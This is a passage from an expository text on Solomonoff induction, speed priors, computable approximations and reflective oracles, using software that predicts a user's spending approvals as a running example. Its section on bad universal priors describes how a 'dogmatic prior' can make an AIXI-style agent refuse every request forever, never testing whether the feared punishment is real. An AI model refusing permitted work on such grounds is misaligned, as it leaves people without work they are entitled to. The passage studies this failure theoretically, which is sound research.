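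As with K, we can still approximate M(x), this time from below, by adding 2^(-length) each time we find another minimal program whose output begins with x. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios, M(xb)/M(x). The estimates of both terms rise, so the ratio can go up or down. It converges, but we can't tell whether its current value is too high or too low.

Sterkenburg points out that, in practice, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument some computable sequence will defeat it for ever. Priors that penalise running time are subject to a limit of this sort.

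An approximation can lose much more accuracy on a particular source than it does on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average logarithmic loss is at most η bits worse than the ideal mixture's. Averaged over all sources according to their prior weights, the extra squared error is only of order η. For a single source μ, it can be of order η × 2^(K(μ)). If μ is a 30-bit rule and η is one millionth of a bit, this is roughly 1,000, compared with about 10 for the ideal predictor.

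Their construction matches the ideal mixture except after one improbable history, where it gives each answer probability 1/2 for a long time. The change hardly affects the average because the history is rare. But a user whose rule produces that history will get predictions no better than a coin toss for perhaps thousands of days.

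## Levin complexity, speed priors and computable approximations

Anyone who approximates M has to decide how long to let each program run. Levin complexity, Kt, makes running time part of the measure. For a string x,

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log2 (steps p takes to output x) }

where the minimum is over all programs p that output x. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Suppose H needs 16 steps for each answer, so that it reproduces the user's first 64 answers in 1,024 steps. Its length is 30 bits and log2 1,024 is 10, so its cost is 40 bits. For a string of a million 1s, running time adds about 20 bits, because no program can write the string in fewer than a million steps.

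### Universal search

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin published in 1973. Suppose we want an output that passes a quick test, such as matching a record of answers or giving the factors of a large number. We don't know which program would produce it, and if we try programs one at a time, the first may run forever. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^(-length of p) of the computing time.

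An ordinary computer can do this in rounds. In the version in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), round i has a budget of 2^i steps, and a program of length l runs for 2^(i − l) steps. H gets one step in round 30, two in round 31, and the 1,024 it needs in round 40. A program finishes in the first round whose number is at least its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number, is the round in which x first appears.

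If the search runs only prefix-free programs, round i takes at most 2^i steps, by the Kraft inequality. Forty rounds therefore take fewer than 2^41 steps, or about 37 minutes on a machine running a billion steps a second. Finding a 100-bit rule that runs as fast as H could take more than 80 quadrillion years.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) states that searching in order of Kt is the fastest way to solve any problem of this kind, up to a constant factor. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, but it is roughly 2^l, where l is the length of the best program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that this limits the method's use. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first practical variants, which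 adjust the time shares during the search and reuse subroutines from simpler problems.

Unlike K, Kt is computable, because it limits how long we need to run shorter programs. Once H has reproduced the record with a length plus log runtime of 40 bits, a 25-bit program can get a lower total only by finishing in fewer than 2^15 steps, so we can stop it at that point. The search always ends, because for any x, a program that contains x verbatim prints it quickly.

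### Two priors that charge for time

Kt depends only on the best program for a string. A speed prior adds up the contributions of many programs, as M does, but gives slow ones less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one based directly on Kt:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p) / (steps p takes to output x), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

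This is M with each program's weight divided by its running time.

Schmidhuber had proposed the original speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. We can think of it as a lottery over the rounds of universal search. Pick round i with probability 2^(-i), choose a program by flipping coins, and check whether it outputs x in the time that the round allows. A program of length l that takes t steps needs a round numbered at least l + log2 t, and the chance of picking one is about 2^(-l)/t. The coins pick the program itself with probability 2^(-l). Its contribution is therefore about

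2^(-2l) / t

so Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes this prior as the counterpart of Kt, in the way that Solomonoff's is the counterpart of K, but S_Kt fits that description better.

Under both priors, the strings that no program can output within t steps have a total weight of at most about 1/t. Schmidhuber chose this property for priors over whole universes because he assumed that whatever computes them has limited resources. If our universe is a sample from his prior, the probability that it will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(-n). Apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, must then also come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. *The New AI* suggests looking for traces of such a generator in data from experiments on entangled particles. One can use the prior for prediction without believing that it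 generated the universe.

Because Schmidhuber's prior counts program length twice, it makes genuine chance exponentially less plausible as a record of coin flips gets longer. A program that copies n coin flips from its input is about n bits long. S_Kt gives each of the 2^n possible records a weight of roughly 2^(-n)/n, for a total of roughly 1/n. Schmidhuber's prior gives each record roughly 2^(-2n)/n, for a total of only about 2^(-n)/n.

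### Error bounds for fast sources

A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Filan and colleagues consider sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. If someone who knows the source makes E errors on average in n predictions, a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most

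E + 2D + 2√(E × D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

When the user follows H exactly, E is zero, and we can limit the number of errors with the same halving argument that gave a maximum of 30 for M. After n answers H has taken 16n steps, so its weight is 2^(-30)/(16n). Ignoring constants, the maximum is 30 + log2(16n) errors, which is 44 after 1,024 answers and 54 after about a million. It keeps rising because H's running time does. Filan and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

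For a user who slips one day in twenty, E is 50,000 after a million answers. With an illustrative D of 50, the bound allows about 3,300 further errors, or about one every 300 days.

Schmidhuber's prior also makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sources that run in polynomial time. For sources that involve chance, the same proof gives a bound that can grow in proportion to n, which guarantees nothing. The user's slips contain about 0.29 bits of randomness a day, and the prior's penalty counts those bits twice. Filan and colleagues suspect that no bound like the one for S_Kt holds here, but they do not prove it.

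### The time it takes to compute them

Both speed priors can be computed, but only slowly. Filan and colleagues prove that the following times are enough to approximate each prior to within any fixed percentage.

| Prior | Any string | String from a polynomial-time program |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | Exponential | Polynomial |
| S_Kt | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

Exponential time grows like 2^n, and doubly exponential time like 2^(2^n), which is 2^1,024 when n is 10. S_Kt takes longer to compute than Schmidhuber's prior because long programs can contribute more of its weight. After k rounds of the search, at most 2^(-k) of the weight of Schmidhuber's prior remains uncounted. For S_Kt, about 1/k could remain, since there may be 2^(k+1) programs of length k + 1 that each finish in k + 1 steps.

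No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior this well for every string. By Putnam's argument, such a program would mispredict every term of some sequence computable in polynomial time, but the error bounds allow only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain why enlarging a mixture does not escape Putnam's argument. If we add a rival that predicts the opposite of what the mixture predicts, the new mixture takes longer to compute and has a similar rival of its own.

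### A short program against a fast one

Suppose, for illustration, that two programs fit everything a user has done so far. One simulates a whole world and points to the user inside it. It is 200 bits long and takes 2^300 steps. The other models only the user's decisions. It is 400 bits long and takes 2^40 steps.

| Measure | World simulation | Local model | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 200 | 400 | Simulation, by 200 bits |
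| Length + log time (Kt) | 500 | 440 | Local model, by 60 bits |
| 2 × length + log time (Schmidhuber) | 700 | 840 | Simulation, by 140 bits |

M gives the simulation 2^200 times the weight of the local model, while S_Kt gives the local model 2^60 times the weight of the simulation. Schmidhuber's prior still favours the simulation because it counts length twice, which turns the simulation's 200-bit advantage in length into 400 bits, more than the 260 bits it loses on time. Different speed priors can therefore favour different programs, which matters for any proposal to use time penalties to protect against simulated worlds.

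Even under S_Kt, the penalty for running time is mild, because a program that is one bit shorter can run twice as long and keep the same weight. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118 by now, but a simulation of 2^300 steps is penalized just 300 bits for its running time. If the simulation took 2^230 steps, which is still infeasible, its length and time penalty would total 430 bits, ten fewer than the local model's total.

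### Hard limits on length and time

The alternative is to exclude slow programs altogether. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) distinguishes complexity under a fixed time bound from Kt, in which the time taken adds to the score. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) define a prior that uses the Solomonoff weights but counts only programs up to a chosen length, and stops each one after a chosen number of steps or once its output is long enough. As these limits rise, the prior approaches M.

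With limits of 500 bits and 2^50 steps, the local model keeps its weight and the world simulation gets zero weight. No later evidence can raise that weight, even if the simulation is correct. Within the limits, speed doesn't matter, so a program that takes 2^49 steps has the same weight as an equally long one that takes 100.

Setting the limits requires some idea of how complicated the source is. Filan and colleagues discuss a method that Vovk published in 1989, in which the limits grow with the length n of the data. Its predictor runs in polynomial time and succeeds on every source within the limits, but it can fail on a source that needs a slightly higher power of n. S_Kt covers every polynomial but takes much longer to compute. A prior with hard limits can still be impractical, since there are about 2^501 strings of 500 bits or fewer, too many to run as programs.

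### Networks trained on random programs

Sampling from the prior with hard limits is much easier than computing it. To draw a sample, one feeds random bits to a universal machine, stops it if it reaches a limit, and records the output. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict such outputs one symbol at a time.

Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the frequencies in the data approach the probabilities of the prior. A network that minimised its prediction loss on the data would therefore make the prior's predictions, provided that it can represent them and that training finds the right parameters. They call these assumptions unrealistic. They also proved that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from a biased distribution instead of by fair coin flips still gives the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. In practice, biased sampling produced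 137 times as many interesting programs.

The experiments used a language with seven instructions and stopped programs after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. Larger networks generally predicted better. They also beat a benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data, with redundant instructions removed. This is an achievement because the networks never saw these programs, but the benchmark is loose, and nobody can compute M itself for comparison.

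A cleaner test used a family of simpler sources for which the exact Bayesian predictions are known. After training on this family, the largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) matched those predictions on sequences of 256 symbols but did badly on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads symbols one after another, coped better with the extra length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee universal prediction. Their training data could not include an example of a rule first changing at the 1,000th answer, because every output stopped at 256 symbols.

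Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Cowsik and colleagues in which the program generator evolves alongside the network. They add that fitting artificial data cannot fully explain success on new inputs. Many rules agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, so the network must already favour some of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are related to small circuits, and small circuits to short programs. It is still an open question whether this bias extends to short programs in general, and what it means for ordinary training methods.

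### Language models as approximations of M

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary language models already approximate the Solomonoff prior M. A model that gives a text x the probability P(x) can be used to compress x to roughly −log2 P(x) bits. The compressed text and a decoder together form a program for x. Wan and Mei add up the weights of such programs. The sum is at most M(x), because M(x) also includes the weights of all other programs for x. Training improves the compression, which raises this lower bound.

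That much is sound, but the result is weak because dominance already gives a lower bound on M from any computable predictor, including a bad one. A rising lower bound also doesn't show that the gap to M is closing, since a program unlike any language model could make M(x) far higher. To predict the next word, Wan and Mei replace the ratio of two values of M with the ratio of their lower bounds, without bounding the error this introduces.

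They also build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters add nothing to the program's length. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that leaves out 16 billion bits. The invariance theorem permits this because the omitted length is a constant, but that constant would be larger than the length of most texts anyone might want to predict.

Wan and Mei's experiments found that language models classified text better when the prompt used examples on which the model had been less confident. This result is useful for choosing examples, but it does not measure how close the model is to M.

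Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, borrow the idea more loosely. They asked GPT-4 for six possible rules for each grid puzzle and scored the rules by accuracy and brevity. The brevity score falls linearly with text length and reaches zero for the longest of the six, whereas 2^(-K) never reaches zero. Barber and colleagues say that their method is not universal.

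### Program length and the geometry of parameters

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a more precise connection between M and models with continuous parameters. It starts from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. One of the theory's central quantities is the learning coefficient, λ. In a regular model, where each parameter has a separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be lower when some parameters are redundant.

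The theorem applies to n independent observations from one source:

−log M(data) ≤ n × (average loss of the best parameters) + λ log n + a term that stays bounded

To prove it, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that uses random input bits to narrow down a region of parameter space. Before printing each observation, the program shrinks the region if it needs more precision, then draws the observation from the distribution at the region's centre. The regions shrink fast enough that rounding to the centre changes the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 5.2, however long the data. Because M dominates the program's output distribution, the program's performance gives a bound on M.

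For a regular model with ten parameters, the learning coefficient λ is 5, so the λ log n term is about 50 bits after 1,000 observations. If redundancy among the parameters reduced λ to 2, the term would be about 20 bits. A lower learning coefficient therefore guarantees a shorter code for the data, as a shorter program does.

The result is only an upper limit on code length, and M may give the data a much higher probability because of some unrelated program. The bounded term also includes the length of the model's description, which could be large. Troiani and Murfet prove their theorem for exact Bayesian averaging over all the parameters, so it does not cover ordinary neural network training, which adjusts one setting of the parameters step by step.

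## Whether simple hypotheses deserve more weight

All the priors described so far favour short programs, though speed priors also account for running time. People who use these priors give several reasons for this preference, but some show only that a prior can't give all hypotheses equal weight, or that a prior with some weight on every hypothesis will eventually predict well. It is harder to find a reason to expect the true hypothesis to be short.

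### Too many hypotheses for equal weights

If each hypothesis is a program and the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a million programs can have a weight of one in a million or higher. Beyond some length, then, every program must weigh less than that. In this sense, anyone who spreads belief over all programs eventually has to favour short ones.

This argument is correct but very weak. It works for any numbered list of the hypotheses, even one in random order, so it doesn't depend on their length. It also doesn't determine the length at which the weights start to fall. A prior could give every 1,000-bit program more weight than any shorter program, as long as the weights eventually fell for longer ones. So we can't use the argument to decide whether H, at 30 bits, deserves more weight than a 60-bit rule.

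### Staying close to every rival

Dominance is a stronger reason to give simple hypotheses more weight. On any sequence, the logarithmic loss of a mixture with weights 2^(-K) is at most 30 bits greater than that of H, whose program is 30 bits long, and at most 400 bits greater than that of a rival with a 400-bit program.

However, every prior that gives all these hypotheses positive weight has the same property. Even a perverse prior that gave H a weight of 2^(-1,000) would never fall more than 1,000 bits behind H. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains why M predicts well, and he doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation.

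Simplicity affects the size of the bounds. Since the weights add up to at most 1, at most 2^30 hypotheses can have a bound of 30 bits or less, and a complexity prior gives these small bounds to hypotheses with short programs. That is a good choice if real sources tend to have short programs, but dominance holds either way.

Defenders of the 2^(-K) prior can cite Hutter's result that no other prior with a short program improves much on it. This is a reasonable case for using 2^(-K) as a default, though the length of the other prior's program again depends on the chosen machine.

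### Occam's razor and the assumption of computability

*Algorithmic Information Theory* lists Occam's razor and Epicurus's rule of keeping every consistent hypothesis among the foundations of M. M provably succeeds on computable sources, which might seem to justify both principles. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs the argument for Occam's razor that he finds suggested in many writings on the subject. The argument is that predictors based on M prefer simplicity and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to reliable prediction.

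Sterkenburg rejects this argument using the theorem that equates the Solomonoff priors with mixtures of lower-semicomputable semimeasures. Under this description, using M to predict means assuming that the source is in this class. A Bayesian mixture succeeds on the sources it includes, so M succeeds if that assumption is true. This gives no independent reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. If anything, it supports Epicurus's rule, because M succeeds by including every computable source.

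The theorem also shows that M is only loosely tied to program length. Suppose we feed a universal machine flips of a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of sixty 1s then has a weight of about 0.002, while a program of thirty 0s, half as long, has a weight of 10^(-30). Yet universal machines produce the same set of priors with this coin as with a fair one. The same prior can therefore favor short programs on one machine and programs full of 1s on another.

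Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor favours simplicity by some standard, because every predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to the records to which it assigns high probability. A record with refusals on exactly the prime-numbered days is simple by the standard of a predictor that assigns high probability to that pattern.

Defenders can reply that computability is a very weak assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter argue from the Church–Turing thesis that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. But the thesis concerns what a person could calculate by following a procedure. Applying it to nature requires the further claim that physical processes are computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. The assumption seems modest for a user who applies a spending limit.

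Another defence resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. Similarly, a mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as the best of them on every sequence, even an incomputable one. Sterkenburg takes this idea seriously, but Putnam's argument defeats it, because the mixture isn't computable and so nobody could use it.

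### Indifference between programs

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the Solomonoff prior from four requirements on an agent that makes predictions, including computability, rationality and time consistency. Computability requires the agent's prediction to be a program. Rationality requires consistent decisions about bets. For example, an agent that would accept each of two bets must accept both together, and it must never turn down a sure gain. They prove that such an agent acts as if it had given each possible sequence a weight. Time consistency requires the agent to keep the relative weights of sequences that the data haven't ruled out, which leads to Bayes' rule.

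An agent could meet these three requirements with almost any starting weights. The preference for short programs comes from indifference, the requirement that the initial choice between programs depend only on their length and the rewards at stake. Treating all infinite sequences of input bits alike, as if each bit were a fair coin flip, gives a program of length l the usual weight, 2^(-l).

Whether this counts as indifference depends on the code. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the first bit of the code separates vegetables from fruit and the second separates apples from oranges, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each object has its own symbol, all three get 1/3. Similarly, if a code first separates users who follow the limit from those who don't, and then divides the second group into the careless and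 the corrupt, the probability that a user is corrupt is 1/4 instead of 1/3.

Sunehag and Hutter deal with this by using a universal machine as the code. Dominance then limits the damage from a poor choice, but they acknowledge that the agent is unbiased only relative to the reference machine.

### Natural and gruesome machines

For rules as short as H, the choice of machine can decide which of two hypotheses has the shorter program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. "Gruesome" refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an emerald "grue" if it has been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one's color.

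A user might follow H for 1,000 days and then do the opposite. In an ordinary programming language, the flipped rule that describes this user is longer than H because it has to include the date and the reversal. But we could build a machine whose output instruction reverses every answer after day 1,000. On this machine, the program that produced H in the ordinary language produces the flipped rule, and H needs extra instructions to undo the reversal. The machine is still universal, and nothing in the definition of M makes it a worse choice than the ordinary language.

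The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that, once we normalise them, their largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero with probability 1. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that it doesn't apply to the short run. On day 999, H and the flipped rule have identical records, so the data can't correct for a choice of machine that gives the wrong one more weight.

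Another defence is to insist on a natural machine, but then "natural" must be defined. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do so. Müller imagined moving at random between machines, with short translation programs making a move more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. One could instead call a machine natural if it has a short translation to and from some reference machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, one must then choose the reference machine.

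### Convergence or computability

Neth argues that the convergence defence conflicts with approximating M, the usual answer to its incomputability. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another computable prior may give that sequence positive probability, and then Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer guarantees that the two will come to agree. Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart's 2018 proof that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which a second gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to evidence that drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

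Neth's simplest example compares two priors. Under one, each answer is a coin toss, and under the other, every answer is certain to be 0, meaning a refusal. After the user refuses 1,000 requests in a row, the probability of another refusal is still 1/2 under the first prior and 1 under the second. Both priors are far cruder than any serious approximation of M, but for every computable prior there is some pattern it fails to learn.

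Defenders of Solomonoff's prior M can either keep universal convergence and accept that nobody can use M, or use a computable prior and accept that the choice of machine may matter forever. They could require all acceptable approximations of M to rule out the same sequences, but this would add assumptions beyond computability, which M was supposed to avoid.

Neth considers the reply that someone could hold the incomputable prior as their real beliefs and use approximations only for calculation. He doubts this is possible, because a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

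The dilemma is sound, but it matters less for simple rules than it may seem. If two approximations both give H positive weight and the user follows H, both will converge on correct predictions. They can keep disagreeing only if the data come from a source that at least one of them leaves out, so what matters is which sources an approximation includes. Theory gives little guidance on which to include. Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M for some universal machine and some limits. M also has no neat substitute, since *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that very powerful computable predictors must be complex.

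### When a bad machine does lasting harm

For prediction, changing the machine adds only a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such limit exists for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose such an agent approves or refuses requests itself and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each day.

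One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes every policy optimal. Suppose only rewards from the software's first m decisions count. The bad machine first reads m random bits, one for each decision, and reverses each decision whose bit is 1 before passing it to the simulated environment. The environment therefore receives uniformly random decisions whatever the software chooses, so every policy has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the software's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

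Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying because it can make almost any computable policy the only optimal one, even "refuse everything". It combines an ordinary universal mixture with a punishing environment. This environment behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while the software refuses everything, but gives zero reward forever after the first approval. Suppose the punishing environment gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The software then assigns about 99% probability to being punished for an approval, so approving has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If refusing everything has an expected reward of 0.02, refusing is better.

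The software never gets evidence that the threat is empty, because it never approves anything. As long as it keeps refusing, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. A predictor that only observes the user doesn't have this problem, because it sees the user's answer every day, whatever it predicted.

Requiring short translations between machines would not exclude the dogmatic prior. According to Leike and Hutter's upper bounds, the bad machine in this example needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the good one. To imitate the bad machine, the good one needs little more than a description of itself and of the policy, and the policy "refuse everything" has a very short description.

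A better remedy is to make the software explore. Leike and Hutter discuss the agent BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero on any universal machine. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely costly or dangerous, such as approving a million-pound request to find out what happens. Software that maximises only the next reward also avoids the trap in prediction tasks, because future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

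### Learning the machine from data

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proposes a prior over the machines, called a hyperprior. Each machine has its own Solomonoff prior, and after each record in a dataset, the machine's weight is multiplied by the probability its prior gave to that record. Suppose machine A starts 10 bits ahead of machine B, but B has convenient instructions for office rules and makes each user's record 20 bits more probable than A does. B leads by 10 bits after one user's record and by 90 after five.

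This method treats a dataset as separate records whose order doesn't matter. Ordinary M would have to treat them as one long string, so its predictions might reflect patterns that come only from how someone sorted the records. Young proves that the hierarchical predictor's total excess loss on a dataset is less than −log2 of the hyperprior weight of the machine that generated the dataset. The average excess loss per record therefore approaches zero as the dataset grows.

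Young also proves that hierarchical priors and ordinary Solomonoff priors form the same class. Training the hyperprior is equivalent to replacing one universal machine with another that suits the data better. The method is as incomputable as M, and its results depend on the initial hyperprior just as M depends on the universal machine.

It also can't correct a bias that the dataset never tests. If every record stops by day 1,000, the machine that reverses answers after that day gives each record the same probability as the ordinary machine it was built from, so no number of such records would change the two machines' relative weights.

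### What "simple" means for hypotheses about people

A rule that is easy to state in English may need a very long program. "Approve whatever a sensible manager would approve" is short because readers already know a lot about managers. An ordinary universal machine has no such knowledge built in, so the program would have to supply it, which could take millions of bits. "Approve on prime-numbered days" takes only a few lines of code. A complexity prior based on such a machine therefore gives far more weight to the prime-number rule, although hardly anyone would follow it.

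A short program does not imply good intentions either. Leike and Hutter note that replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. This change takes a fixed number of extra bits, however complicated the goal is. The hypothesis that a user wants to protect the budget may therefore have nearly the same prior weight as the hypothesis that the user wants to waste it. An observer could usually tell which is true from the user's decisions within days, unless a user who wanted to waste the budget had a reason to imitate one who wanted to protect it.

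Program length also contains no information about how common each kind of person is. If one employee in 1,000 takes bribes, a prior that matches the workforce should favour honesty by about 10 bits. The difference in program length could be 3 bits or 50, and the bribe-taker's program could be the shorter one. Young's method could learn the right figure from several thousand employees' records if the records show who took bribes.

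## Predicting an agent's actions with a prior over policies

To predict an agent, we can replace programs that print a string with programs for policies. For the user, the history h consists of past requests and answers, plus today's request. Each policy π starts with the usual weight, in proportion to 2^(-length of π), and the mixture ζ gives the next action a the probability

ζ(a|h) = sum of w(π|h) × π(a|h), over all π

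where w(π|h) is the policy's current weight. Once the agent has acted, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by π(a|h) / ζ(a|h).

### Five policies and one user

Suppose the user's limit is 1,000 pounds and the mixture contains only five policies, whose lengths here are illustrative. One approves everything (8 bits), one tosses a coin (10 bits), and one is like H but has a limit of 500 pounds (29 bits). The other two are H itself (30 bits) and a version of H that slips at random one day in twenty (40 bits). Each number in the table is a policy's length plus its log loss in bits on the answers so far, and the policy's weight is proportional to 2^(-number).

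| After | Approve everything | Coin toss | Limit of 500 | H | H with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | 29 | 30 | 40 |
| Day 1: 400 approved | 8 | 11 | 29 | 30 | 40.1 |
| Day 2: 1,500 refused | out | 12 | 29 | 30 | 40.1 |
| Day 3: 700 approved | out | 13 | out | 30 | 40.2 |
| Day 20, all as H predicts | out | 30 | out | 30 | 41.5 |
| Day 30, all as H predicts | out | 40 | out | 30 | 42.2 |
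| Day 31: 1,200 approved by mistake | out | 41 | out | out | 46.5 |
| Day 37, no more slips | out | 47 | out | out | 47.0 |

On day 2 the mixture assigns approval a 94% probability, because "approve everything" has eight times the weight of the coin toss. A refusal then eliminates that policy, and the predictions stay close to 50% for the next two weeks. The mixture assigns the right answer a probability of 75% after 20 answers and 99.95% after 30.

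Exact rules like H are a fragile way to describe people, who make mistakes. The user's first slip permanently rules out H. The mixture then relies mostly on the coin toss, and its probability for the right answer drops to about 51%. The policy with slips gains about 0.93 bits on the coin toss each day the user gets it right, so it reaches the same weight after six such days.

A fuller mixture would recover faster because it would include the policy "H, except on day 31", which needs 12 bits for the date and a few more for the exception. This policy is competitive after one slip, but each further slip adds another dozen bits or so, compared with only 4.3 bits for the policy with random slips.

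### People are much longer than thirty bits

The user's full policy covers what they would do when tired, or when someone asks for something nobody has asked for before. If it takes a billion bits to describe, which is a guess, Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error to about 350 million. Somebody who answers one request every working day for 40 years gives only about 10,000 answers, so the bound guarantees nothing about how accurately those answers are predicted.

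Dominance still gives a guarantee, which holds even if no policy is true. The mixture's logarithmic loss exceeds that of any policy by at most the policy's length in bits, so the mixture does nearly as well as any short policy that is roughly right. If the user slips on 50 of 1,000 days, the 40-bit policy with random slips loses 286 bits, so the mixture loses at most 326, compared with 1,000 for giving two possible actions even odds each day.

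Longer policies outweigh shorter ones once there is enough data for their better predictions to offset their extra length. Suppose a 200-bit policy accounts for the fact that most slips happen just before a holiday, and has a log loss of only 0.1 bits a day. It starts 160 bits behind the 40-bit policy and gains about 0.19 bits on it every day, so it has the greater weight after about 860 days. The mixture does not need the billion-bit description to improve its predictions.

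However, a rule can have low loss on the whole record and still make terrible predictions in unusual cases. If ten of the user's 10,000 answers concern a rare kind of request, a rough rule can get all ten wrong and still have a small average loss. The user also acts on things that the software doesn't record, such as a phone call from the finance department. These influences look like chance in the software's record, and more days of the same data may not help to explain them.

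### When the user is also a predictor

The theorem that M converges to correct predictions assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. Kalai and Lehrer studied this condition in 1993 for players who learn to predict each other in a repeated game.

A user who just applies a limit meets the condition. But the user may also be an ideal reasoner, who predicts the software with a Solomonoff mixture M and then chooses the best reply. Although M belongs to the class it mixes over, an agent that acts on M's predictions does not, because choosing the best action requires comparing quantities that no program can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is therefore missing from its own hypotheses. If the software and the user are both agents of this kind, the theorem does not apply to either, because neither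 is among the other's hypotheses.

Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. If we add the user's policy to the software's mixture, the software's predictions change, and so does its best policy. The user's mixture may not include this new policy. If we add it there, the user's best policy changes as well, and so on. We need a class of policies that already contains the best replies to mixtures over its own members.

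Small classes like this are easy to find. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Consider the policies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, follow Kalai and Lehrer in noting that the best reply to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same type. But the players in this example know the game in advance and consider very few policies. The class of all policies, by contrast, is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

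### How a reflective oracle stops the regress

Suppose the user wants to be unpredictable. Each day the software and the user simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The software wins if the choices match, and the user wins if they differ. Game theorists call this matching pennies. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, each may try to simulate the other, and then neither finishes. A device that could tell which ordinary programs halt would not help, because it could not predict programs that use the device.

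*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) lets both programs toss coins and gives them access to the same imaginary device, called an oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program E returns 1 greater than p?", where E may also use the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

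The exception for ties prevents paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is a tie, so a random answer is allowed.

For matching pennies, let s be the probability that the software chooses 1 and u the probability that the user does.

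1. The software wins with probability u if it chooses 1, and 1 − u if it chooses 0. It writes down a test program that returns 1 with probability (u − (1 − u) + 1) / 2, which equals u. It asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2, and chooses 1 if the answer is yes.
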